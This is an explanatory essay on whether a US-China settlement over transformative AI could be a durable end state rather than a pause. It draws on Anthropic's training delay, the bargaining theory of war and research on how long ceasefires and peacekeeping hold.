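# What makes an end state for transformative AI durable rather than a temporary pause

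## What separates an AI end state from a pause?

Transformative AI is AI powerful enough to change the economy and the balance of power between states as deeply as the industrial revolution did. Superintelligence, a more extreme possibility, is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Developers in the United States and China are racing towards both, which takes a great deal of compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI. Compute is expensive and bulky, so it is easier to monitor than ideas, and many plans for governing AI begin with it.

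An end state is an arrangement for transformative AI that has no built-in expiry and that the parties have no strong reason to leave. A pause is a halt or slowdown that lasts only until a date, a condition or a change of mind. Either can end in relapse, meaning a return to open or secret racing to develop AI, much as a peace can relapse into war.

An AI end state and a pause can be hard to tell apart from outside. Suppose two countries agree not to train larger models for five years. In the second year, inspectors see nothing that would be different under a permanent agreement. But both governments know when the limit expires, so each has a reason to keep its engineers together and its chips ready for that day, and to wonder whether the other will start a few months early.

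A treaty of unlimited duration can still turn out to be only a pause, because how strong a reason a party has to leave depends on what it could gain by leaving, and that changes with the technology. Conversely, two rivals who renewed a two-year deal twenty times would have stayed out of a race for forty years, even though they had formally agreed only to a string of pauses.

### Three proposed end states

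In an international monopoly, a single jointly governed body develops the most advanced AI. Member states close their own leading programmes or merge them into the common one, and they share its results and control over it. The race ends because no rival programmes remain. Whether this lasts depends on members staying in, outsiders not developing the most advanced AI themselves, and who controls the body in practice.

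Under verified restraint, rivals keep their own AI programmes but hold them to limits that each can verify, for example by counting chips or inspecting data centres. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of superintelligence, have drafted such an agreement. A coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research while letting people keep using today's safe applications. Verification is central to the draft because the parties do not trust each other. The halt would last until AI development can proceed without the risks of extinction, instability and misuse, so by the definitions above the draft describes a pause with a demanding condition for ending it. Rivals could use the same arrangements to maintain permanent limits.

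In a defensive balance, many actors hold advanced AI and there is no ban. No one gains by attacking, either because defence is strong or because retaliation is certain. Nobody has to sign an agreement, so this is the easiest of the three to enter. It is perhaps also the easiest to lose by accident, because a discovery that favours the attacker could upset the balance without anyone breaking a promise.

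### A pause in practice: Anthropic's delay

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, is a recent contrast. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted time to strengthen its security and improve alignment, the work of making a model behave as people intend. No particular incident prompted the delay, and the company will extend it if its safety progress by January is not good enough, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

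The delay has a date and a condition, and it depends on one company, which can change its mind, so it is a pause on every count. Amodei does not present it as anything more. He wants to build the same technology more slowly, but he calls stopping or pausing AI development in general "both infeasible and undesirable", because he thinks authoritarian states must not build the technology first and because he expects great benefits from it.

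Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that Anthropic's six-week delay of one training run postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. The estimate comes from the forecasting model of the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group that wants to hold off superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026). The group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect. The effect is small because Anthropic continued its research during the delay.

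Something similar happens with another of Amodei's proposals, a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a new frontier model to help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the AI Futures Project's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. During the wait, researchers would keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. All these numbers come from one forecasting model of a process that nobody has yet observed, so their sizes are uncertain. It is easier to believe that halting one activity gains little time if the activities around it continue.

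Amodei considers six weeks substantial because the gap between one American AI company and the next is usually a few months at most, and their lead over Chinese developers seldom exceeds six to twelve months. He is measuring how much ground a company loses to its rivals, while Lifland is measuring how much time the world gains. A unilateral pause sets back whoever pauses considerably but delays the danger very little, which is enough to make it hard to sustain.

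Amodei and Lifland also disagree about what should come next. Amodei relies mainly on American legislation, supported by talks with China. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so an international deal is probably necessary. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that it is serious, and to return to slow development only if negotiations fail. The pause in his plan is a way to reach a settlement, and its value depends on whether one is reached.

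### What now binds the United States and China

No agreement between the United States and China limits how capable an AI system either country may build. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the two governments said they would set up a communication mechanism for AI-related incidents and hold a dialogue on AI in November (Fortune, *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). The White House named the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Before the leaders met again, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would share methods of testing models and create a direct alert channel for serious incidents, but would go on competing (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The dialogue does not commit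 either country to slowing AI development (ChinaTechNews.com, *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026).

The November summit in Shenzhen added statements of principle. Xi Jinping called for coordination against AI's security risks and for AI to always remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that Xi and Donald Trump had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This comes closest to a rule, but it concerns military use and would leave both countries free to train whatever AI they like. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) described an agreement on minimum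 guardrails, a phrase that sets no limit by itself. The same article reported that Washington had tightened its restrictions on advanced AI chip exports to China just before the meeting. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, listed AI chips and export controls among the disputes still open.

So the two countries currently have neither a pause on AI nor an end state. A hotline makes accidents in a race less likely but does not stop the race. The closest thing to a pause between them is their trade truce on tariffs, which their leaders extended by two months in September. Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management suggested an effort to make stability more durable. He may be right, but the two countries have not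 yet set any AI limit that could be breached.

### Measuring how long a settlement lasts

Durability is a matter of degree. The usual statistical measure is the hazard rate, the chance that a settlement breaks in a given period if it has lasted until then. If the yearly hazard rate is a constant *h*, the share of settlements still standing after *t* years is (1 − *h*)^*t*.

If settlements had a 5 percent chance of collapsing each year, to use an invented figure, half would be gone by the middle of the fourteenth year. About 60 percent would last ten years, and about 21 percent would last thirty. A settlement whose risk of collapse sounds tolerable over one year therefore offers poor protection over a generation.

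Real hazard rates rarely stay constant. The table compares two constant hazard rates with one that starts high and then drops. All the numbers are made up.

| Yearly risk of collapse | Standing after 10 years | Standing after 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent throughout | 90 percent | 74 percent |
| 5 percent throughout | 60 percent | 21 percent |
| 10 percent for five years, then 1 percent | 56 percent | 46 percent |

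The last two rows look almost the same at ten years, but by thirty, more than twice as many of the settlements with the rough start survive. The hazard of a pause with a fixed end date may stay low for years and then jump on the day the pause expires. A good record in the early years is therefore weak evidence that an arrangement will last.

A falling hazard rate can also mislead, because fragile settlements tend to fail first. Suppose fifty settlements each have a 1 percent yearly risk of breaking down and another fifty each have a 20 percent risk. The average risk is 10.5 percent in the first year. After ten years, most of the fragile settlements have failed and the average risk among the survivors is about 3 percent, although no individual settlement has become safer. Testing whether peace grows stronger with age therefore requires separating real strengthening from this selection effect.

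An end state can have a low hazard rate and still be bad. An international monopoly might last for a century because its directors controlled AI strong enough to crush every challenge. Strict limits might last just as long and deprive sick people of medicines that better AI would have found. Amodei counts such benefits among his reasons not to stop AI development. A short pause, by contrast, may be worthwhile if a company uses it to protect a model from theft.

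### How far wars are a guide

Researchers have no record of settlements over transformative AI from which to estimate a hazard rate, so they have to borrow one, and the ends of wars are a reasonable source. In both cases, rivals have no higher authority to enforce their bargains. The contest is costly and the parties could do better by stopping it, yet each fears that the other will use the lull to grow stronger. Scholars of war call this a commitment problem: both sides would gain from a deal, but at least one cannot credibly promise to keep it later. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed by 1,386 employees of AI companies, describes a similar bind, in which every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and the world lacks the technical and governance tools to slow down together. Wars have also ended often enough, and on varied enough terms, for scholars to compare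 the settlements that held with those that did not.

The comparison with peace after a war is weaker in several places. Fighting shows the combatants who is stronger, and they can set the terms of peace accordingly. No battle has shown which of two AI programmes is stronger, and developers can keep their best systems private. So a government that overrates its own programme may sign terms that it soon resents, or refuse terms that it should accept.

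The balance of power also shifts faster with AI. Armies and economies usually take years to overtake one another, whereas a lead in AI may be only a few months. According to ABC News, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's internal data in 2026 and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping with the work. An agreement that matched the balance of power when it was signed could be out of date within a year. Yearly hazard rates estimated from past wars may therefore be too low for AI, and monthly rates might be more suitable.

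The third difference is what happens after a failure. When a ceasefire breaks, the parties can often negotiate another. If ceasefires last twenty years on average and the fighting between them lasts two, a country is at peace about nine-tenths of the time, which many people would accept. A breakout is a secret or sudden advance that breaks an AI agreement and aims at a decisive lead. A single success might be final, because the winner could then prevent any further contest. In that case, the chance of getting through thirty years without a single collapse matters more than the average share of time at peace. Much depends on the response window, the time a country has to answer a breakout before the lead becomes decisive. The lessons of war carry over fairly well if rivals have a year to catch up or retaliate, because a broken AI agreement then resembles a broken ceasefire, but they carry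 over badly if rivals have only a few weeks.

At least one difference between an AI settlement and a peace settlement may make the AI settlement more durable. Former enemies negotiate after suffering deaths, losing territory and failing once to live in peace. If the United States and China reach a settlement before fighting over AI, the record of past wars may overstate their risk of relapse.

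## Why do rivals who have made peace fight again?

War destroys things that even the winner would have kept in peace, so two governments that divide land or influence by fighting would both have done better to agree on the same division beforehand. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked how a war could still start between governments that know how destructive it is and calculate sensibly. His answer also explains how peace can collapse, because a settlement is a bargain that lasts only while both sides prefer it to fighting.

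### Some deal beats fighting

Suppose two people can keep $100 if they agree how to split it. Either can instead start a fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. Fighting is then worth $30 on average to each, an expected $50 minus the $20 cost. Neither will accept less than $30, and any split that gives each person between $31 and $69 leaves both better off than fighting.

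The same reasoning applies in general. Suppose the prize is worth 1, side A's chance of winning is *p*, and fighting would inflict losses of *a* on A and *b* on B. War is worth *p* − *a* to A, so A prefers any larger share to fighting. B prefers any deal that leaves A with less than *p* + *b*. The gap between these two limits, which Fearon calls the bargaining range, is *a* + *b* wide. It exists whenever war causes losses, provided that the prize is divisible and leaders do not enjoy gambling with it.

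A settlement is safe while its terms lie inside the range that both sides prefer to war, as an even split does in the $100 example. If one side's chance of winning later rises to 80 percent, fighting becomes worth $60 to it, and it will no longer settle for $50. Any split that gives the stronger side between $60 and $100 is still better than war for both, so they could renegotiate. Fearon notes in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) that governments often try to do so when relative power shifts. Rivals therefore fight again only when the terms no longer fit the balance of power and something also prevents them from agreeing on new ones.

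### Hidden strength

One obstacle is that both sides may expect to win. If each person in the example is certain of victory, each values fighting at $80 and no split satisfies both. Fearon argues that fully rational leaders with the same evidence would not disagree like this, so at least one must know something the other does not, perhaps about their army or how long their public would support a war. They could tell each other, but a government can get better terms by exaggerating its strength, so its rival discounts whatever it says. In Fearon's model, a statement that requires no sacrifice leaves the risk of war unchanged.

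In July 1914 Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian military measures against Serbia. Three days earlier Germany's foreign secretary had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the warning had little effect. To be believed, a state has to do something a bluffer would not do, such as mobilising troops, and steps like that bring war closer.

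A strong side may also hide its strength because revealing it would reduce its advantage. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost sure they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian weaknesses in Northeast Asia. But convincing the Russians would have required revealing how Japan planned to win, which would have made winning harder. The Russians kept refusing to compromise, and Japan attacked.

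Fighting tends to correct rivals' mistakes about each other's strength and resolve. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, cites Fearon's observation that after a few years of civil war both sides usually understand each other's capabilities and resolve quite well. A peace made at that point should start from good information, but that information becomes outdated as each side rearms and reorganises partly out of the other's sight. Their estimates can drift apart until one side thinks the terms no longer reflect its strength. Inspections slow this process.

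But better information can also lead to war. Britain and France made growing concessions to Hitler in the 1930s because they were unsure how much would satisfy him, and at Munich in 1938 they let him take part of Czechoslovakia. When he occupied the rest of the country the following March, British leaders became more certain of his aims and more willing to fight. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote of Hitler's demands in the east that he did not "see any way of accommodating him". Powell uses this case to argue against theories that explain war by uncertainty alone, because in those theories a well-informed government would always rather make a concession than fight.

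### Stakes that no one can divide

Fearon accepts that rivals could go to war over something they cannot divide, but he doubts that this happens often. The Franco-Prussian war of 1870 grew out of a dispute over which prince should take the Spanish throne. A throne seems indivisible, and doubtless no one considered having the candidates take turns. But governments can usually add money or a concession on another matter, and they could even draw lots, as Mafia families have done to share out construction contracts.

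Powell goes further, arguing that an indivisible stake is really a commitment problem. If war would give one side the whole territory with some probability, a lottery with the same odds would give each side the same chance without the destruction, so both should prefer the lottery. The difficulty is getting the loser to accept the result. A settlement that awards an indivisible stake therefore lasts only as long as the loser has strong enough reasons not to reopen the question.

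### Promises that a stronger rival will not keep

Commitment problems can wreck a settlement even when neither side hides information or makes a mistake. In an example with invented numbers, two rivals divide a prize worth 1 this year and another worth 1 next year. A war now would decide who gets both prizes and cost each side 0.1. One side is in decline but would win now with probability 0.6, so war is worth 0.6 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.1 to it and 0.7 to the rising side. That adds up to 1.8 out of a possible 2, so a deal could leave both better off than fighting. If the declining side took 0.6 each year, for instance, it would get 1.2 and its rival 0.8.

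Next year, though, the rising side will be stronger, and it will give the declining side only what that side could then get by fighting over the one remaining prize. So the most the rising side can credibly offer today is all of this year's prize plus that amount.

| Declining side's chance of winning next year | Value to it of war next year | Best credible offer over both years | Value to it of war now | Result |
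|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.1 | Peace |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | Balanced |
| 0.1 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.1 | War |

In the bottom row, the rising side would promise to give up 0.2 next year, because even after handing over this year's whole prize it would end up with 0.8, compared with 0.7 from war. But next year it will have no reason to keep that promise. The declining side knows this, so it attacks now.

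The table assumes that the rising side makes the last offer, as in Fearon's 1995 model of preventive war, which a government starts because it expects to be weaker later. If the declining side made the last offer, the rising side would accept anything as good as war. War is worth 0.8 to the rising side in the bottom row, so the declining side would keep 0.2, for a total of 1.2, and peace would hold. The right to propose new terms can therefore matter as much as the terms themselves. But a treaty that gives the weaker side this right still depends on the stronger side continuing to respect it.

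In Powell's own model the declining side makes the offers, but war can still break out because the prize returns every year without end, while the declining side can gain at most one year's prize before power shifts. Suppose war would destroy a fraction *d* of the prize and both sides care about the future almost as much as the present. War follows if the rising side's chance of winning jumps in a single year by more than *d*/(1 − *d*). If war would destroy a tenth of the prize, a jump of just over 11 percentage points is enough. If it would destroy half, no jump is large enough. Peace is thus most fragile when power shifts fast and war would destroy little, and a large shift may pass peacefully if it is gradual.

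Germany's leaders were in roughly this position in 1914, when they feared the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have offered to hold back in the Balkans, but nobody could have held it to that promise once it was stronger. Fearon stresses that in such cases the declining side may fight because it dreads the terms it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect to be attacked. A rising power can sometimes prevent this by limiting its own growth or giving up some sources of its strength. In older European diplomacy, a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too.

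Power can also shift because one side strikes first. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Peace between states in this position can hold without outside enforcement only if the increase in the chance of winning from striking first, rather than being struck first, is smaller than the two sides' combined costs of war. Powell treats this as another power shift, since a government that keeps negotiating gives its rival the chance to strike. Fearon thinks a first-strike advantage seldom causes a war by itself. Europe's leaders in 1914 believed strongly in striking first, yet they had lived at peace with the same weapons until then.

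A settlement may itself shift the balance of power if one side gives up a source of strength. In 1939 Stalin wanted some tiny Finnish islands, apparently to defend Leningrad. Finland refused to cede them, partly because it expected him to use the advantage to press for more, and the Soviet Union went to war. Powell reports a later result of Fearon's that a government can make concessions step by step without a war if each one shifts the odds of winning only slightly. The danger comes from a concession, such as a mountain pass, that changes the odds abruptly.

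Rivals can also return to war because deterring each other costs too much. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried that the cost of keeping a deterrent ready indefinitely "would either drive us to war" or into some kind of dictatorship. In Powell's version of this problem, at least one patient government prefers war once fighting would destroy less than the two sides spend on deterring each other. A settlement that leaves both sides heavily armed can therefore fail even if the balance of power doesn't change.

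### Why a long future makes terms harder to agree

Many political scientists expected rivals who will deal with each other for a long time to cooperate more easily, because each can punish cheating later. Fearon argued in a 1998 article that rivals must first bargain over the terms and then enforce them, and that a long future helps only with enforcement.

In his model, cooperation ends for good once either side detects cheating. A side keeps its word as long as

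*r* × *L* ≤ ln((*g* + *c*) / (*g* − *z*)).

Here *r* is the rate at which a side discounts the future, *L* is the time its rival needs to detect and respond to cheating, *g* is what the side gets from cheating until the rival responds, *c* is the cost of open rivalry, and *z* is the side's share under the deal. Suppose *r* is 10 percent a year, *c* is 1 and each side's share is 0.5. If *g* is 2, the deal can survive a delay of almost seven years. If *g* is 20, it can survive a delay of only about nine months, or about seven months if one side's share is only 0.2. Unequal deals are more fragile because the side with the smaller share has less to lose by cheating.

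This assumes that the victim can still punish the cheat. Repetition doesn't help the gunslingers keep the peace, since a dead man cannot retaliate, and a breakout in AI could have the same effect if it left the other side no time to respond.

A deal can be harder to reach if both sides expect it to last, because its terms will matter for decades and each side has more reason to hold out for better ones. Fearon gives an example, using the slowest case his model allows, in which leaders who discount the future by 10 percent a year reach agreement within a year about 63 percent of the time. At 5 percent, the same formula gives about 39 percent. The model includes only two possible deals, and Fearon concedes that bargaining theory gives no clear answer when the parties can propose any compromise.

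Fearon's main historical case is the early Cold War. Verification was hard because the Soviet Union refused on-site inspections for fear of spying, but he argues that a dispute over terms was the greater obstacle to a deal. In 1955 John Foster Dulles, the US secretary of state, wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely and that this bargaining power "should not be cheaply relinquished". He preferred a costly race to a deal because he expected the Soviet Union to tire of it first.

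If Fearon is right, an end state for AI should be harder to negotiate than a pause, because a pause leaves the lasting terms open. His theory also offers two explanations for why the United States and China have so far agreed on vague principles. Governments that do not believe they could enforce a deal tend to settle for general statements, and a government that expects to pull ahead has reason to wait. The public record does not show which explanation fits better.

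### Applying the theory to AI

In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* (2025), Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, applied Fearon's two main causes of war to AI. He expects hidden strength to be a serious problem. Satellite images and public records allow a fair estimate of how much computing a rival's data centres can do. They show much less about which algorithms run there or what the resulting systems can do, because a better algorithm can run on the same chips without changing how the building looks from above. Delaney notes that spies inside the leading project would help.

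Two governments could therefore agree on exactly what chips each had and still disagree about who was ahead. The leader might struggle to prove its lead, as Japan did in 1904, because a convincing demonstration could help the rival copy the method. Even if both sides obeyed limits on compute, the balance could still shift because one side's algorithms could improve faster.

Delaney considers commitment the worse problem. He thinks it more than 50 percent likely that a country which built superintelligence alone would gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that the rest of the world could no longer constrain it. It could then ignore every earlier treaty, so its rivals might prefer to attack before that happens. In the two-year example, this corresponds to the declining side's chance falling almost to zero. He adds that a rival's superintelligence would be quite acceptable if the rival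 could guarantee to share the benefits and not dominate others. No believable guarantee exists yet, but he hopes that better lie detection, or AI that refuses to help its owners disempower other countries, might supply one.

The size of the expected shift in power is disputed. One reader who had studied the question put the chance of a decisive advantage at below 10 percent, because even superintelligence would struggle to disable a nuclear power's ability to retaliate. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* similarly argues that AI as capable as people might find the best military gamble, but war would remain a gamble. If the sceptics are right, a country that falls behind keeps much of its bargaining power and the prospects for peace are better. But leaders act on the shift they expect, so a false belief in a decisive lead could still start a war.

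Delaney recommends more openness about AI capabilities but warns that a government might be more alarmed by what it learns. Britain's experience with Hitler supports this warning. Openness prevents wars that start because governments misjudge each other's strength, but it can hasten war if it shows a government that its rival will soon be able to break any promise.

### Leaders who are divided or irrational

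All these models treat a country as one sensible person. Fearon knows that leaders may enjoy the gains of a war while soldiers and citizens suffer for it, and he calls such causes very important in practice, but he leaves them out. Powell includes them in a model where a ruling faction decides whether to go to war and shares the country's gains with an opposition.

Suppose that war would destroy a fifth of the prize and that one country would win with probability 0.6. If it acted as a single actor, that country should accept any share above 0.48, and its rival would concede up to 0.68. Suppose also that whichever faction holds office takes 80 percent of the country's share, and that victory would raise the ruling faction's chance of staying in office from 50 to 90 percent. That faction would reject any share below 0.71, which is more than the rival would concede, so war follows even though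 both countries lose. The same could happen with AI if a government expected winning the race to keep it in power. A durable settlement therefore has to be acceptable to the people in office as well as to the countries that sign.

The objection that leaders are irrational is stronger against the part of the theory about hidden information. If secrets were the main reason leaders misjudged strength, a leader who met unexpected resistance in a crisis should conclude that the opponent was militarily stronger than he had thought. Fearon knew of no clear case of this. He suggests that leaders may more often disagree about strength because they cope differently with a complicated world. If so, inspectors could give two governments identical facts about AI and the governments could still disagree widely, much as Delaney and his critic do.

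Commitment problems are harder to dismiss, because a leader doesn't need to reason especially well to see that a rival who becomes much stronger may break its promises. Emotion could make such a leader attack too early or trust the rival for too long.

Secrets and the lack of a higher authority to enforce bargains also cannot by themselves explain why one settlement breaks and another holds, because all rivals face both. Fearon accepts this and looks to factors that vary, such as how fast power shifts and how much the rivals would lose by fighting. Erik Gartzke argues in *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) that even after accounting for these factors, the outbreak of a particular war is partly chance. At best, the theory can identify what makes a settlement more likely to break down at any given time, and only statistics on many past settlements can show how much each factor matters.

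## What predicts whether peace between states lasts?

Virginia Page Fortna's *Scraps of Paper?* (2003) examines 48 ceasefires between pairs of warring states from 1946 to 1997. War had broken out again after 21 of them by the start of 1998. The book reports that stronger agreements make peace last longer, even after allowing for how the war ended, how destructive it was and how evenly matched the two sides were. The terms that stood out were demilitarised zones, explicit guarantees from outside powers, peacekeeping, and joint commissions in which both sides settle disputes.

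Negotiators can choose the terms of an agreement but not the two countries' history or the result of their last war. If Fortna is right that terms affect how long peace lasts, a well-drafted AI treaty could outlast a badly drafted one between the same rivals. She also considered the view that terms merely reflect how likely peace already was, in which case better drafting would achieve little.

### How terms can keep the peace

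Most ceasefires between states depend on reciprocity. Each army holds its fire as long as the other does, because both fear retaliation. Fortna (2004), in *Interstate Peacekeeping*, explains why this arrangement is fragile just after a war. One side may see a chance of a quick victory. Either may mistake the other's precautions for preparations to attack. A patrol may stray across the line, draw fire and start a chain of retaliation that neither government wanted.

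Good peace terms reduce the incentive to attack. A demilitarised zone makes surprise harder because an attacker has to cross it in view of the other army. If another state guarantees the peace, an attacker also risks fighting an additional enemy. A state that openly breaks its promise may also lose foreign aid or diplomatic support.

Inspections reduce uncertainty. Inspectors can confirm that an army is where it should be, and they can establish who started a clash, which matters because an aggressor has reason to blame the victim. Consent to inspection is also informative, because a government that plans to attack has more to lose from intrusive monitors and is more likely to refuse them.

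Joint commissions help control accidents. When shots cross the ceasefire line, a government without a commission can ignore them and look weak, or it can shoot back. With a commission, it can lodge a formal complaint and wait for an investigation.

Changed incentives address the commitment problem, and inspections address hidden strength. Bargaining models of war leave out accidents because they assume that governments choose every step. Accidents would also happen under an AI settlement. For example, a company might exceed a training limit without its government's knowledge, and the rival government would have to decide quickly whether the violation was a deliberate breakout.

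### Why peacekeepers appear to do harm

Unarmed monitors or lightly armed peacekeepers were present after 34 of the 48 ceasefires on Fortna's list. War resumed after 18 of those 34 (53 percent), but after only 3 of the 14 ceasefires without them (21 percent). Taken alone, these figures would suggest that the presence of monitors or peacekeepers makes war more likely to resume.

Selection is another possible explanation, because peacekeepers may go where peace is most likely to fail. Suppose a hundred pairs of states make peace. Fifty pairs are so hostile that 80 percent of them will return to war without peacekeepers, while the other fifty are tired of fighting and only 10 percent will. Peacekeepers go to forty of the hostile pairs and ten of the tired ones. They cut the failure rate to 60 percent among the hostile pairs they go to and make no difference to the tired ones. War then resumes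 in 25 of the 50 cases with peacekeepers and 12 of the 50 without, even though the peacekeepers prevented eight wars.

Fortna first examined whether peacekeepers went to easier or harder cases and found that, on balance, they went to the harder ones. They were much more common after wars that ended in a draw than after wars that one side won, and they were never present where the winner had eliminated the loser or replaced its government. New missions were more likely between evenly matched opponents and after wars with many belligerents. A few results pointed the other way, such as new missions being less likely after wars that had threatened one side's existence.

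She then used a Weibull model to estimate how much each factor multiplies the hazard rate of another war. The model lets this rate rise or fall steadily as peace continues. It controlled for about ten other influences, including the military result, battle deaths, past disputes and changes in relative power. Monitors cut the risk of war by 85 percent and armed peacekeepers by 90 percent.

Suppose a settlement without peacekeepers has a 10 percent chance of breaking each year (an invented figure). An 85 percent cut in that risk would lower it to 1.5 percent and raise the chance that the settlement lasts ten years from 35 to 86 percent.

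The number of peacekeepers made no detectable difference. This is consistent with peacekeepers working mainly by observing and mediating, since a force that deterred attack by fighting should do better when it is larger. Fortna probably understates the effect of peacekeepers, because her model gives them no credit for peace that holds after they leave.

Fortna's method can allow only for differences she could measure. Diplomats may send monitors to rivals they sense are ready for peace, and no dataset records that judgment. The usual remedy is to find something that influences whether peacekeepers arrive but does not otherwise affect whether peace lasts. Fortna could not find one, because almost everything that attracts peacekeepers also affects whether peace lasts.

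Earlier researchers studied United Nations involvement of all kinds, including mediation and resolutions as well as peacekeeping. Jonathan Wilkenfeld and Michael Brecher found that UN involvement made no difference to whether the parties had another crisis within five years, but they did not account for the UN's tendency to step into the most serious crises. Paul Diehl, Jennifer Reifschneider and Paul Hensel accounted for the level of violence and the history of conflict, among other factors, and still found no effect. Suzanne Werner found that enforcement by outsiders was associated with a higher risk of war, though she warned that outsiders might be guaranteeing peace where it was most precarious. In her book *Peace Time* (2004), Fortna argues that states likewise put more effort into their agreements where peace is hardest to keep. If so, a simple comparison of strong and weak agreements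 will understate how useful strong terms are.

### What monitors achieved on the ground

The case histories in Fortna's article suggest that monitors are good at containing small incidents but poor at stopping a government that has decided to attack. UN observers arrived in Kashmir after the first war between India and Pakistan, and for almost seventeen years they helped contain clashes along the ceasefire line. In 1965 Pakistan sponsored a guerrilla campaign across the line. An open invasion would have been more effective militarily, but Pakistan did not want to look like the aggressor. The observers reported what was happening, and U Thant, the UN Secretary-General, drafted a public report. When Pakistan objected, he withheld it because he thought that blaming either side would make the fighting harder to end. India concluded that it could not rely on the UN.

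An AI inspectorate could face the same choice. Inspectors who found a hidden data centre might lose access to the country if they publicly accused its government, but if they stayed silent, the other side would stop trusting them. A treaty can ease this dilemma by requiring inspectors to publish what they find.

The Sinai peninsula shows the value and limits of peacekeeping that depends on consent. After the 1956 war, a UN force was stationed on Egypt's side of its border with Israel. That border was largely quiet, while Israel's borders with Syria and Jordan were not. In 1967 Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, asked the force to leave, and it had no right to stay. Israel treated the request as a sign that Egypt was about to attack and struck first. Fortna observes that belligerents can expel peacekeepers they have accepted, but not secretly. Expelling AI inspectors would give a similar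 warning, but it would be useful only if the other side had enough time to act on it.

After El Salvador and Honduras went to war in 1969, the Organization of American States sent observers, withdrew them, and sent them back several times. Clashes died down when the observers were present and flared up after they left. This is the closest the record comes to an experiment, because the two countries and their quarrel stayed the same. But the observers returned because fighting had broken out, and some of it might have subsided without them.

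When rivals had neither a decisive result nor peacekeepers, small clashes tended to grow. China invaded Vietnam in 1979 and withdrew within weeks without settling the border dispute. Skirmishes continued, and renewed fighting in the 1980s killed about 3,000 people.

### Ceasefires with a deadline

Peace between states is most precarious just after the fighting ends and becomes more stable with time, though part of this pattern may only reflect the weakest settlements failing early. A deadline raises the risk again. In an article for the political science site Good Authority, Fortna expected the January 2025 ceasefire between Israel and Hamas to be in most danger at the start and again when its six-week first phase ran out. That phase expired at the beginning of March without agreement on the next, and Israel resumed large-scale attacks later that month.

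Negotiators use phases because they limit how much each side loses if the other cheats. Each side makes a small concession and continues only if the other does too. Two AI rivals could start in the same way, perhaps by opening a few data centres to inspection before limiting any training. But each new phase also gives both sides an occasion to leave the agreement.

The first Arab-Israeli war shows that a truce with a deadline can hold until it expires. In June 1948 the two sides accepted a four-week truce under UN observers and, according to Fortna, complied with it through its final day, even though attacking shortly before the end would presumably have brought an advantage. A ceasefire that was supposed to be permanent followed in July and lasted three months.

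The armistice agreements of 1949 held for almost eight years between Israel and Egypt and almost twenty between Israel and both Syria and Jordan. The signatories had intended them to last only until they reached a political settlement. When none came, the commissions for resolving disputes became places for trading accusations, and most had stopped working by the mid-1950s. Temporary arrangements can therefore keep the peace for a long time, but they weaken over time if the underlying dispute remains.

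### Whether the fighting had settled anything

Some scholars think that how a war ends matters more for lasting peace than the text of the agreement that follows. Werner and Yuen (2005), in *Making and Keeping Peace*, accept that monitoring, penalties and rewards can help former enemies cooperate, but argue that peace also depends on whether both sides have similar expectations of what would happen if they kept fighting. Those expectations converge when one side consistently wins battles. If each side has won some and lost others, both may still believe that another campaign would improve their terms.

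Outside pressure can stop a war before either side has learned what it could win by fighting on. Werner and Yuen found that these ceasefires, which they call unnatural, were significantly more likely to fail. In the bargaining model, the pressure temporarily makes fighting worse for both governments, so they accept a deal they would otherwise refuse. When the outsiders lose interest, the deal no longer matches what either government thinks it could win.

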